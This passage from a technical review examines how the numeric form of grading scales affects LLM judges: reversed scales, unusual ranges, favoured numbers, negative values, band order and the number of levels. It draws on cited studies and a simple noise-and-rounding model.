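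Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the direction of the numbers and kept the criteria the same. In the ordinary prompt, 5 means excellent and 1 means very poor. In the reversed prompt, 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor. To compare the two grades, they mapped the reversed one back:

restored score = 6 − reversed score

If a prompt reverses the five-band scale so that 1 is the best grade, subtracting the score from 6 converts it back to the ordinary scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula would be 1 minus the score. A judge that rates a summary good but not excellent might write 4 under the ordinary prompt and 2 under the reversed one. The 2 converts to 4, so the grades agree. If the judge writes 4 both times, the second score converts to 2, and the judge has given the number more weight than the meaning the prompt assigned to it.

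Some grades would change even without the reversal, because judges don't always reproduce their own grades. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the ordinary prompt twice and used the agreement between those two runs as a baseline:

reversal deficit = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and the restored reversed run

Both terms are exact agreement. A positive deficit means that reversing the numbers changed more grades than simply asking again.

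Judges with similar agreement after reversal can have different deficits from their baselines. On SummEval, a public set of news summaries with human ratings, Gemma-4-31B gave the same grade after reversal in 0.808 of cases and GPT-5.4 in 0.819. When nothing changed, Gemma reproduced its own grade in 0.977 of cases and GPT-5.4 in 0.862. Gemma's deficit is therefore about 0.17, and GPT-5.4's is about 0.04. Of the seven judges in the study, Gemma had the second-highest agreement after reversal but the second-largest deficit.

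A judge with a small deficit isn't necessarily a good one. A judge that picked grades at random would have a deficit of about zero, and so would one that gave every answer a 3, since a 3 stays a 3 when the scale is reversed (6 − 3 = 3). A team that never intends to reverse its scale might reasonably prefer Gemma, whose grades are so consistent when repeated. Because the deficit is based on exact agreement, it doesn't distinguish a judge that misread the direction of the scale from one that merely wavered between neighbouring bands.

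Kim and colleagues tested the seven judges on five benchmarks, for a total of 35 judge-benchmark pairs. The deficit was positive in 34 pairs and zero in the other. In 30 pairs it exceeded 0.02, the margin the researchers treated as large enough to matter, and in 25 of those the 95% confidence interval was also entirely above zero. The table shows the deficits on two of the benchmarks.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen-Bench |
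|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.03 | 0.05 |

BiGGen-Bench matters most for five-band prompts because it has a written description for every level, whereas the prompts for the other four benchmarks label only the two ends of the scale. Even with full descriptions, the numbers evidently still affect a judge's grades. It is harder to tell whether the descriptions help, because the two benchmarks also differ in what the judge has to grade. Some of the deficit could also come from the order of the descriptions. The researchers reversed BiGGen-Bench's scale by moving the descriptions from one number to another, so if the numbers stayed in ascending order on the page, the best description moved from the bottom of the list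 to the top.

Extra noise from the unfamiliarity of reversed scales explains little of GPT-4o mini's deficit. Kim and colleagues ran the ordinary and reversed prompts twice each on part of SummEval. The judge's ratings agreed in 90% of cases between the two ordinary runs, 87% between the two reversed runs, and only 65% across the two prompts.

The size of the deficit also depended on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their largest deficit on coherence or relevance and their smallest on consistency (whether the source supports the summary). On BiGGen-Bench, theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know and believe) was among the three most affected abilities for six judges, while grounding (staying true to the supplied context) was the least affected on average. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check an answer against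 an outside reference. If so, a fact-checking scale is fairly safe from this problem. But safety was the second most affected ability despite fairly explicit criteria, and the seventh SummEval judge, GPT-5.4, had its largest deficit, 0.087, on consistency.

### Averaging over both directions

A developer who doesn't want the direction of the scale to influence the result can grade every answer on both the ordinary and the reversed scale, convert the reversed grade back, and average the two. An answer with an ordinary grade of 4 and a converted grade of 3 gets 3.5. On the two benchmarks with human ratings, Kim and colleagues found that averaging brought the grades closer to people's in 13 of 14 cases, although the rank correlation rose by at most 0.04. The other three benchmarks consist of pairs of answers with a known winner. On these, averaging led to the correct choice more often than a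 single ordinary run in 17 of 21 cases.

Averaging scores from the ordinary and reversed prompts takes two judge calls per answer. Two calls with the same prompt also average out some random error, so they are a fairer comparison than a single call. Kim and colleagues compared mixed and same-prompt pairs for four open-weight judges on all five benchmarks. Mixing did not clearly beat both two ordinary runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, which tests preference and safety, mixing beat two ordinary runs by 2.8 percentage points but two reversed runs by only 0.2, probably because the reversed prompt was simply better there. With the same judge on SummEval, mixing did slightly worse than two ordinary runs.

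Averaging scores from both scale directions is therefore useful mainly because the result no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of direction, which can matter for a leaderboard. On BiGGen-Bench, which compares four systems, reversing the scale changed the top system for two of the seven judges. If the aim is closer agreement with people, a second call in the same direction may work as well.

### Odd ranges and favoured numbers

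Four of the same researchers also changed the numbers themselves. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5 mini grade identical answers on thirteen numeric ranges. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, and others were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48 and −3.7 to 8.9. The researchers converted every score to a common scale:

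converted score = 100 × (score − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible)

The study's prompt instructed the judge to consider correctness, completeness and quality and to return "only one numeric score" between the two ends of the range. It neither required nor forbade decimals, so the judge could write 4.5, and "0 to 5" was not strictly a six-level scale. The prompt also had no band descriptions. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about a scale with steps of 0.25, where the judge has five permitted values and a description of each.

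The comparison between 0 to 5 and 0 to 1 is still of interest, because developers often treat the two as interchangeable:

| Benchmark | Average, 0 to 5 | Average, 0 to 1 | Answers that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86.5 | 85.7 | 9% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 70.7 | 67.4 | 21% |
| GPQA (expert science questions) | 77.5 | 73.1 | 21% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 85.1 | 84.6 | 10% |
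| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 97.4 | 94.9 | 5% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 80.2 | 28% |
| WildBench (real user queries) | 85.3 | 81.3 | 19% |
| WritingBench (writing) | 89.9 | 86.0 | 19% |

The last column probably exaggerates the effect of the range, because it includes run-to-run variation. In the reversal experiment, GPT-5 mini gave a different grade on 17 to 27% of items when it repeated an ordinary five-point prompt, and one level on that scale is worth 25 converted points. The benchmarks were different, but the figures are close enough that run-to-run variation could account for much of the column.

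The averages are harder to dismiss because they were lower on the 0-to-1 scale for all eight benchmarks. One possible reason is rounding. A judge using whole numbers has to choose between 4 and 5 for a nearly perfect answer, while on the 0-to-1 scale it can give 0.95. Rounding can't fully explain the drop, though, because the even finer 0-to-100 scale slightly raised the averages on the mathematics and science sets. Whatever the cause, a drop of 4 points can move a system below a pass mark even if its answers are the same.

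The largest effects appeared in a follow-up test of narrow ranges, with the 0-to-100 scale as the reference. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, 59.2% of converted scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points, and on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% did. The differences on the second scale were large because the judge's most common score was 7.0, given in 58.5% of cases. That is a natural score for a very good answer, but it converts to only 80 points, since (7.0 − 6.2) ÷ (7.2 − 6.2) is 0.8. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, the same score converts to 100 points, and only 16% of scores differed from the reference by more than 10.

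On the scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the judge most often gave 4.6, which converts to 90 points. That is exactly 10 below a perfect score, so the 59.2% figure may depend partly on how the software rounded. An awkward maximum did no particular harm when it was close to a number the judge often used. On the scale from 1.3 to 2.04, for example, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to about 95 points, and only 12% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

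A scale from 0 to 1 avoids this problem because 1 is both the maximum and an obvious number for an excellent answer. Judges may still concentrate their grades on one of the permitted values, a tendency called bunching, but the conversion adds no further distortion.

An unusual range changed some judges' scores much more than others'. Kim and colleagues had 17 models score science and mathematics answers, first on a scale from 0 to 5 and then on one from 0.74 to 1.48. The converted score moved by more than 10 points for 5% of answers with Qwen3.7-Plus and 13% with GPT-5.4, but for 88% with Gemma-3-4B and 99% with Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were often more stable, with 17% for gpt-oss-120B and 51% for gpt-oss-20B. However, Llama-3.1-70B still reached 94%, and among the Qwen3 models the smallest was the most stable.

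Scores can shift a lot without changing which system ranks first. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini grade answers from eight models on MATH-500 and Arena-Hard with six of the ranges. On Arena-Hard, the range from 0.74 to 1.48 lowered the average by 9.8 points compared with 0 to 5, yet the order of the eight models stayed the same under every range on both benchmarks. The models were far apart in quality, so their order was less likely to change. Pass/fail results based on a fixed pass mark would have been much more sensitive to the choice of range.

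### Two remedies that a five-band prompt already contains

Kim and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One listed the permitted scores, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct answer, the minimum to a completely incorrect one, and something in between to a partly correct one. The table shows how many scores on the range from 6.2 to 7.2 still differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0-to-5 scale.

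| Benchmark | Range only | With a list of scores | With the ends explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65% | 25% | 3% |
| AIME | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| GPQA | 84% | 67% | 23% |
| LiveCodeBench | 94% | 81% | 29% |
| IFEval | 93% | 83% | 54% |
| Arena-Hard | 97% | 94% | 72% |

Explaining what the lowest and highest scores mean helped much more than listing the scores. It worked best in mathematics, where "fully correct" has a clear meaning, and least well on the open-ended requests in Arena-Hard, where the judge gave the maximum to only 24% of answers. Reserving the maximum for a perfect answer has the same drawback as using a word such as "entirely" in the top band.

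A well-written five-band prompt includes both remedies, since it lists the five permitted values and describes what earns each one. A judge given this prompt should therefore favour particular numbers less than a judge given only a numeric range. This is an inference, because the researchers never tested a prompt that described every score.

### Do judges have favourite numbers?

GPT-5 mini may give 7.0 so often because of a bias towards certain numbers that is unrelated to the answers it grades. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) tested for this kind of bias by asking five small open models for random numbers within a scoring range. An unbiased model would give each number equal probability. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus-7B favoured the highest number, Gemma-2-9B favoured both ends of the range, and Qwen2.5-14B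 and Mistral-7B favoured 1. These biases changed with the range, and changed again when instructions for a grading task came before the request, so a prompt writer can't rely on a general list of numbers to avoid.

Asato and colleagues then used the preferences to correct the judges' grades. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a raw score, or logit, to each candidate. The researchers adjusted it as follows:

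corrected logit = original logit + λ × log(equal share ÷ share in the random draws)

The setting λ, tuned on examples with human scores, controls the strength of the correction. With five grades, an equal share is 20%. If a model picks 4 in 40% of its random draws, a full-strength correction (λ = 1) halves the weight of 4 and doubles the weight of any grade the model picks in 10% of them. The developer needs access to the model's probabilities to apply the correction.

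The correction improved the average rank correlation with human scores on three of four tasks. With the task instructions included in the random draws, the correlation rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries, from 0.56 to 0.62 for how related two sentences are, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for how similar they are. Most of that last gain came from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47, while the average for the other four models rose by only about 0.02.

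The fourth task, grading the helpfulness of chatbot replies, hardly improved (0.13 to 0.14). It was also the only task whose prompt described every level. Four of the five judges gave most replies a 3 on the scale from 0 to 4, although 4 was the most common human grade. The judges did not favor 3 in their random draws, so the correction made 3 even more likely. Asato and colleagues attribute the failure to the models' limited ability. The wording may also have contributed, because level 3 was for a response that succeeds but "could be slightly more comprehensive", which fits almost any decent reply. If a judge overuses one band on a described scale, it makes sense to check that band's description before its number.

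### Zero and negative numbers

Numbers also carry their own meanings, for people as well as language models. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, describe a 1991 survey experiment in which people answered on a scale from −5 to +5 or from 0 to 10. Both scales had the same end labels. Respondents chose the lower half less often when it had negative numbers. A low positive number suggests a quality is absent, whereas a negative one suggests its opposite is present.

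Jo and colleagues tested five models on sixteen scales, varying the number of points, the use of negative numbers, and whether the judge could give decimals. They sorted the converted scores into low, middle and high, and counted how many texts changed category when one feature of the scale changed. For the sentiment of film reviews, 8 to 10% changed, compared with 13 to 15% for political leaning and 29 to 40% for toxicity. These figures include ordinary variation between runs. Still, negative numbers affected toxicity ratings most, plausibly because sentiment has a natural zero between good and bad, while toxicity starts at none and goes up. The judges appeared to treat 0 as "not toxic" even when it was the middle of the scale, so they rated many texts as highly toxic.

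Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found the same problem when ten models used a scale from −3 to 3. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the models rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points higher than human raters did. The choice among the other scales (1 to 7, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100) changed the average toxicity rating by only 0.07 points, which suggests that sensible scales give similar averages.

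The scales from 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 were also slightly more accurate for individual texts, with an average error of 0.44 points against 0.55 for the other two. This isn't evidence for the band values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, because the examples in the 0-to-1 prompts had two decimal places, which gave the judge about a hundred possible scores. The less accurate pair also included the troublesome scale from −3 to 3.

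The two studies seem to disagree about whether a rubric protects against the effects of the scale, but their rubrics differed. Adding one made almost no difference in Jo and colleagues' experiment, where the rubric listed aspects of the quality, such as different dimensions of toxicity, without describing what each score meant. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's longest prompts did explain the scores, and these prompts reduced the problems with negative numbers. They also contained more examples and a reasoning procedure, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the difference suggests that a rubric has to describe the levels, not just the criterion, to keep the numbers themselves from influencing the grades.

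### Letters, Roman numerals and the order of the bands

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested the format closest to a five-band prompt, with five levels that each had their own description. The standard version listed the levels from 1 to 5. Each variant changed one feature, by listing the levels from 5 to 1, shuffling them, or replacing the numbers with letter grades (E to A) or Roman numerals (i to v). The table gives the share of grades that changed for the most and least stable of the five judges, as a range over four benchmarks. The last column covers all five judges on the two benchmarks with human ratings, which makes ten comparisons.

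| Change to the prompt | Grades changed, GPT-4o | Grades changed, Qwen3-8B | Cases with higher rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed from 5 to 1 | 20–24% | 32–46% | 8 of 10 |
| Shuffled | 19–28% | 34–37% | 3 of 10 |
| Letter grades | 18–20% | 28–37% | 5 of 10 |
| Roman numerals | 16–23% | 31–40% | 3 of 10 |

Li and colleagues set the temperature to zero but never ran the standard prompt twice, so an unknown share of these grade changes is random variation between runs. Most of the changes were small. The GPT-4o grades that changed moved by an average of 1.0 to 1.3 bands, depending on the prompt change and the benchmark.

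They recommend "intentional yet meaningful deviation from convention", such as listing the best band first or using letters. The evidence for this is thin. Listing from 5 to 1 usually brought grades closer to human grades, but the largest gain in rank correlation was 0.03, and letters helped in only half the cases. Shuffling, which they advise against, improved GPT-4o's rank correlation on both human-rated benchmarks. The judge models are also old, and a newer one could easily give different results.

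A score attached to an example had a larger effect than any change of label or order. Li and colleagues found that adding a reference answer marked 5 changed 35 to 49% of grades, and agreement with people was then consistently among the best they measured. Reference answers marked 1 to 4 tended to shift the grades of DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 models towards the number shown. A developer who adds only one example to a rubric is therefore safer choosing one from the top band.

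Order matters partly because some judges favour certain positions in the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the levels so that every score appeared equally often in every position, which let them separate a preference for a position from a preference for a score. A judge without a position preference would choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. On two benchmarks with human ratings, gpt-oss-20B chose the first position in 26 to 28% of cases, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last in 29 to 31%. The larger gpt-oss-120B chose the five positions almost equally often. Listing the best band last would therefore tend to raise Gemma-3-27B's grades, and listing the worst band last would tend to lower them.

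Changing the order of the levels changed the top-ranked answer for 15 to 41% of prompts. For gpt-oss-20B, averaging grades over ten orders raised the correlation with human ratings by about 0.08 compared with ten runs in the usual order, but it did little for judges without a strong position preference. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders provided roughly two-thirds of the benefit. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' warning about shuffled lists, since a single shuffled list may confuse a judge, but averaging over several cancels part of its position preference.

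### Choosing decimals, integers or words

None of these studies compared three sets of labels (0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, 1 to 5, and words) on the same five descriptions. The evidence for choosing among them is therefore indirect, and the choice probably matters less than the descriptions when the judge is capable and the descriptions are clear.

When the judge grades in words and software converts them to numbers afterwards, as in the Databricks scale, the judge can't favour a particular number, misread the direction of a numeric scale or invent a value such as 0.8. The team can also change the bands' values later without grading anything again, for instance if it decides that the bands shouldn't be equally spaced. But words have associations of their own, and a judge may choose "neutral" because the answer sounds neutral, regardless of the band's description. Each label should therefore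 summarize its description, and the prompt should tell the judge to follow the description if the two seem to conflict.

The integers 1 to 5, with 5 as the best, are also a reasonable choice. Software can subtract 1 and divide by 4 to convert them to the values from 0 to 1. Integers suit methods that read the model's probabilities, like Asato and colleagues' correction, because a single digit is easier to handle than "0.75", which a model usually writes as several tokens. Negative numbers make sense only where zero has a meaning, such as a tie between two answers.

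Decimals are acceptable if the prompt lists all five values and describes each one. The software should reject any other value and ask the judge again, because rounding 0.9 to 1.00 or 0.75 would choose a band that the judge didn't choose. An instruction that says only "give a score from 0 to 1" creates a different scale, with the same endpoints but without the five defined bands.

A team should keep its labels and their order fixed while it compares results over time. If it has to change them, it can grade a sample of old answers with both versions to see how far the averages and pass rates move. Before putting a judge into use, the team can run the reversal test cheaply on about a hundred answers, grading each one twice with the normal prompt and once with the numbers reversed. If reversal changes many more grades than repetition does, the team can try word labels or another judge before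 it pays for two calls on every answer.

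## How the number of levels trades repeatability against precision

Replacing a scale of 0 to 100 with five bands will almost certainly make the judge repeat its grades more often. Part of that improvement would appear even if the judge were as unsteady as before, because a coarse scale hides small changes. Makers of digital calipers rely on the same effect, according to *Uncertainty Due to Finite Resolution Measurements* (Phillips, Toman and Estler, 2008). They typically choose a display coarse enough that repeated measurements of one object nearly match. An extra digit would make the caliper more accurate, but customers often take matching readings as a sign of quality.

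### A model of noise and rounding

Suppose every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The judge estimates this quality with a random error and reports the level nearest its estimate. The errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within 0.05 of the true quality. The calculation ignores effects at the two ends of the range.

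Take two readings of the same answer that are 0.05 apart. On a five-level scale the boundaries between levels are 0.25 apart, so the chance that one of them falls between the two readings is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. The grades match in the other 80% of cases. On an eleven-level scale, with boundaries 0.1 apart, they match half the time. On a 101-level scale they never match. In general:

chance of a match = 1 − gap ÷ step (or zero if the gap is wider than the step)

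The gap varies from one pair of readings to the next. The difference between two readings also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2, or 0.071. Averaging the chance of a match over all possible gaps gives

share of matches = 2Φ(d) − 1 − (2 ÷ d) × (φ(0) − φ(d)), where d = step ÷ (noise × √2)

Here φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d, and Φ(d) is the area under the curve to the left of d. For five levels, d is 3.54 and the share of matches is 77%.

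Rounding also moves each grade away from the reading, by anything up to half a step in either direction. If every error in that range is equally likely, the average squared error is step² ÷ 12. In this model the rounding error is independent of the judge's noise, so the two variances add up:

total error = √(noise² + step² ÷ 12)

The table shows the results for this judge and for a less steady one with noise of 0.15.

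| Levels | Step | Matches, noise 0.05 | Total error, noise 0.05 | Matches, noise 0.15 | Total error, noise 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 77% | 0.088 | 42% | 0.166 |
| 11 | 0.10 | 49% | 0.058 | 18% | 0.153 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 6% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.150 |

For the judge with noise of 0.05, the two grades for an answer differ by 0.056 on average on all three scales. With 101 levels, nearly every pair differs by a few hundredths. With five levels, 22.6% of pairs differ by a whole band (0.25) and the rest are identical, so the average is the same (0.226 × 0.25 = 0.056).

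Which scale looks better depends on the statistic. Going from 101 levels to five raises exact agreement from 6% to 77% but lowers the ICC from about 0.97 to 0.92, because the ICC accounts for the size of each disagreement.

### When coarse bands are worth it

The precision lost to banding depends on the width of a step compared with the noise. A step as wide as the noise raises the total error by 4%, a step twice as wide by 15%, and a step five times as wide by 76%. With noise of 0.15, using five bands raises the error only from 0.150 to 0.166, because the extra detail in a finer scale is mostly noise.

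Rounding to five bands still adds a little error, so the bands are more accurate than a fine scale only if they also make the judge more consistent, for instance because clear descriptions leave less room for interpretation. A judge with noise of 0.15 on the fine scale would need to have noise of about 0.13 on the bands to be equally accurate. A judge with noise of 0.05 on the fine scale could never be as accurate on the bands, because five-level rounding alone produces an error of 0.072.

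Averaging many grades from the same judge doesn't always help either. Phillips and colleagues show that the average of many rounded readings stays biased towards the nearest mark when the noise is less than about half the gap between marks. Suppose an answer has a true quality of 0.80. With noise of 0.05, the judge gives it 0.75 in 93% of cases and 1.00 in the rest, so the average is 0.77. With noise of 0.15, the grades spread over more bands and the average is 0.80. The average is less accurate at the lower noise level because the grades rarely cross a band boundary.

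Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, ran simulations with essentially the same model, using 2 to 100 levels. When the noise stayed the same, the correlation between grades and true scores rose quickly up to about four to six levels and levelled off somewhere between five and ten, and adding more levels never lowered it. They then let the noise grow with the number of levels, reasoning that people struggle to tell 61 from 62. The best number of levels was then seven if the noise grew slowly, five if it grew at a medium rate and four if it grew fast.

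Sun and colleagues assumed the growth rates that produce these optima, so the results don't establish that five is the right number in any particular case. They do show that five bands can be more accurate than a finer scale only if the judge's noise increases on finer scales. Only measurements can show whether it does, such as those in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100.

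### Agreement by chance

Two graders who pick levels at random will sometimes match, and they match more often when there are fewer levels. If they use all the levels equally often, the rate is 50% with two levels, 20% with five, 9% with eleven and 1% with 101. The usual correction is

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge with noise of 0.05, this formula turns 77%, 49% and 6% into 0.72, 0.43 and 0.05. The five-level scale still scores much higher, mostly because it hides small differences, which the formula doesn't correct for. Weighted kappa with squared distances and the ICC handle this better.

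The chance figures above also assume that graders use every level equally often, which judges seldom do. If two judges each give 0.75 to 60% of answers and 0.50 to the rest on a five-band scale, they will match by chance 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16). *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* reports that as the number of categories rose from two to eight, the estimate of chance agreement that assumes equal use fell from 50% to 12.5%, and the corrected reliability rose from 40% to 64%. The real chance agreement and the real reliability hardly changed. A team using such an estimate could therefore make its judge look more reliable by adding bands the judge never uses.

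The same arithmetic seems to lie behind one argument for seven levels. Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories*, simulated pairs of raters on scales with 2 to 100 levels and held their exact agreement fixed. At 60% exact agreement, the ICC was 0.54 with seven levels and 0.59 with 100, so they concluded that little is gained beyond seven. But the correction formula gives almost the same values, 0.53 and 0.60, for 60% agreement with chance agreement of 1/7 and 1/100. The plateau comes from the formula and would appear for any raters. Holding exact agreement fixed is also a strange assumption, because in the noise model a rater who matches 60% of the time on seven levels would match only about 5% of the time on 100.

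The same confusion can arise with real data. *Using 4+ to grade near-normal muscle strength does not improve agreement* compared one group of raters using a standard medical scale with another using a version with one extra level. Percentage agreement was no higher with the extra level, yet kappa was 0.14 with it and 0.05 without it. Both values are very poor, and the researchers warn against reading much into the comparison because the number of categories differed.

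### Collapsing fine grades into bands

A fair test puts both sets of grades on the same scale before comparing them. The judge grades each answer twice from 0 to 100 and twice with the five-band prompt. The experimenter then rounds the 0-to-100 grades to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 and compares how often each prompt's two grades match exactly.

Suppose the judge has noise of 0.05 on the fine scale, so that its repeated grades match 6% of the time before rounding to five bands and 77% after. If the five-band prompt also gives 77%, the band descriptions did not make the judge more consistent, and the team could have kept the fine grades and rounded them whenever it needed bands. If the prompt gives 89%, the noise has halved, which is a real improvement. A result below 77% would mean that the band descriptions made the judge less consistent. If the team compared the five-band prompt only with the unrounded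 6%, all three results would look like large improvements.

The rounding needs care because judges give some numbers more often than others. If a judge alternates between 85 and 90, its rounded grade jumps between 75 and 100 because the cut-off is 87.5, whereas a judge that alternates between 90 and 95 always rounds to 100 and appears perfectly consistent. The band descriptions also may not divide quality into equal ranges. For example, "Every main claim has support but some minor detail does not" might cover everything that the judge would otherwise grade from 60 to 95. One solution is to use a separate set of answers to choose cut-offs that give each band the same share of grades as it receives under the five-band prompt. This also makes chance agreement about equal for the two prompts.

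The experimenter should settle the rule for collapsing levels before seeing the results, because the choice can change which model scores highest. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* collapsed scores from 1 to 5 into three categories and compared them with an expert consensus. With the scores grouped as 1–2, 3 and 4–5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest weighted kappa, at 0.19 against 0.15 for Gemini 3 Pro. With 1–3, 4 and 5, Gemini led by 0.50 to 0.45. Collapsing can also favour graders who often use the middle of the scale, as *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found after reducing verdicts of 0, 0.5 and 1 to two levels.

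### What happens when people get more categories

Psychologists and survey researchers have argued about the best number of response categories for about a century. In one of the most thorough experiments, Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person rated the same five aspects of service on eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. Only the ends of each scale had labels, "very poor" and "very good". One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again. The table shows some of the results. Its last two columns give the respondents' own ratings of the scales out of 100.

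| Points | Correlation between first and second ratings | Correlation with an overall rating | Ease of use | Room to express feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81 | 73 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 77 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

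Preston and Colman's clearest result is that two, three and four points were too few. They recommend seven, nine or ten points and consider the popularity of five-point scales less justified, but their data support five points better than this suggests. The correlation between the two sessions did not differ significantly between the five-point scale and any other, and respondents found five points the easiest to use.

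The noise model predicts the drop from 0.94 to 0.90 at 101 points only if noise grows with the number of levels. The response method could also explain the drop, since respondents wrote down a number on the 101-point scale but circled one on the others.

The number of points can shift averages too. For *Do Data Characteristics Change According to the Number of Scale Points Used?*, Dawes (2008) surveyed members of the public by telephone, asking eight questions. Groups of 300, 250 and 185 people used five-, seven- and ten-point scales. After conversion to a score out of ten, the five- and seven-point scales gave the same average, while the ten-point average was 0.3 lower. The spread and shape of the answers were almost the same across the scales. Dawes didn't measure repeatability, so the study mainly shows that averages from before and after a change of scale may not be comparable.

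The strongest human evidence for five points comes from Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*. They analyzed more than 45,000 interviews from 23 European countries, in which people said how much they agreed with statements about immigration and their own lives. Because each person answered the same question in two formats, the researchers could estimate the share of variation in the answers that came from the opinion itself, which they call the question's quality. It was 0.53 with five points, 0.39 with seven and 0.38 with eleven.

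Validity fell from 0.75 to 0.56 and then 0.53 as the scales got longer. Random error explains almost none of this decline, since reliability, which reflects random error, was about 0.71 to 0.72 on all three scales. Validity fell because longer scales gave people more room to use the numbers in their own way, and each person did so consistently. For LLM judges, the nearest equivalent would be two models that each repeat their own grades well but use a score of 80 for different levels of quality. Fewer levels might then improve agreement between judges without improving repeatability.

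This result may not apply to band prompts, for two reasons. First, the five-point scales had a label for every category, whereas the longer scales had labels only at the ends. Revilla and colleagues used an earlier estimate of the effect of labels to calculate that a fully labelled seven-point scale would reach about 0.42, still well short of 0.53, but they didn't test this directly. Second, they believe the result is specific to agree–disagree questions, where a person has to translate an opinion about immigration, for example, into a degree of agreement with a statement. They expected more categories to help on scales whose labels describe the quality itself, as bands do.

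### Human ratings of generated text

Among studies of human raters, the one whose task was most like an LLM judge's favoured finer scales. *RankME* (Novikova et al., 2018) collected ratings of 300 texts from three text-generation systems, with three crowd workers per text. Some workers used a six-point scale. Others used magnitude estimation, in which they scored each text relative to a reference text with a fixed score, giving twice the score to a text that seemed twice as good. A third method, also called RankME, added a direct comparison of the systems' outputs. The table shows the ICC when workers rated each criterion in a separate task.

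| Criterion | Six-point scale | Magnitude estimation | RankME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Informativeness | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The gains didn't come only from finer scores. Magnitude estimation also gave workers a reference text, and RankME let them see competing outputs side by side. Both methods allowed any number, so the rise from 0.27 to 0.42 for naturalness came entirely from the comparison. When workers rated all three criteria at once, the six-point scale had the highest ICC for informativeness, at 0.93 against 0.59 and 0.72 for the other two methods. A later study, *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021), also found that ranking was more reliable than a seven-point scale for the coherence of summaries. It wasn't more reliable for repetition, because most summaries got the top score and there were few differences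 to rank.

### Why judges with described bands may behave differently

Each extra level in a rubric needs a description, whereas an extra point in Preston and Colman's questionnaire was just another number. Bellarmine University's *How many levels of quality should we represent in a rubric* warns teachers that clear descriptions become hard to write with four or more levels, and that graders may ignore complicated wording and fall back on unwritten assumptions. Noise could therefore start to grow at fewer levels than it does in surveys. Replacing a scale of bare numbers with five good descriptions could also reduce noise, an effect that surveys with labels only at the ends couldn't detect.

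The usual explanations for human limits don't transfer easily to LLM judges either. Preston and Colman link their preference for about seven points to the limits of short-term memory, and Sun and colleagues mention fatigue and mental overload. A judge that grades each answer in a fresh call doesn't build up fatigue from earlier answers. It has other weaknesses, such as a bias toward certain numbers, but there is no reason why these should make seven levels the best choice.

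Differences in respondents' generosity also raise survey correlations. A generous respondent in the restaurant study would have given high ratings in both sessions, which raised the correlation between them. When one judge grades a thousand answers, its generosity affects all of them, so it can't help tell them apart.

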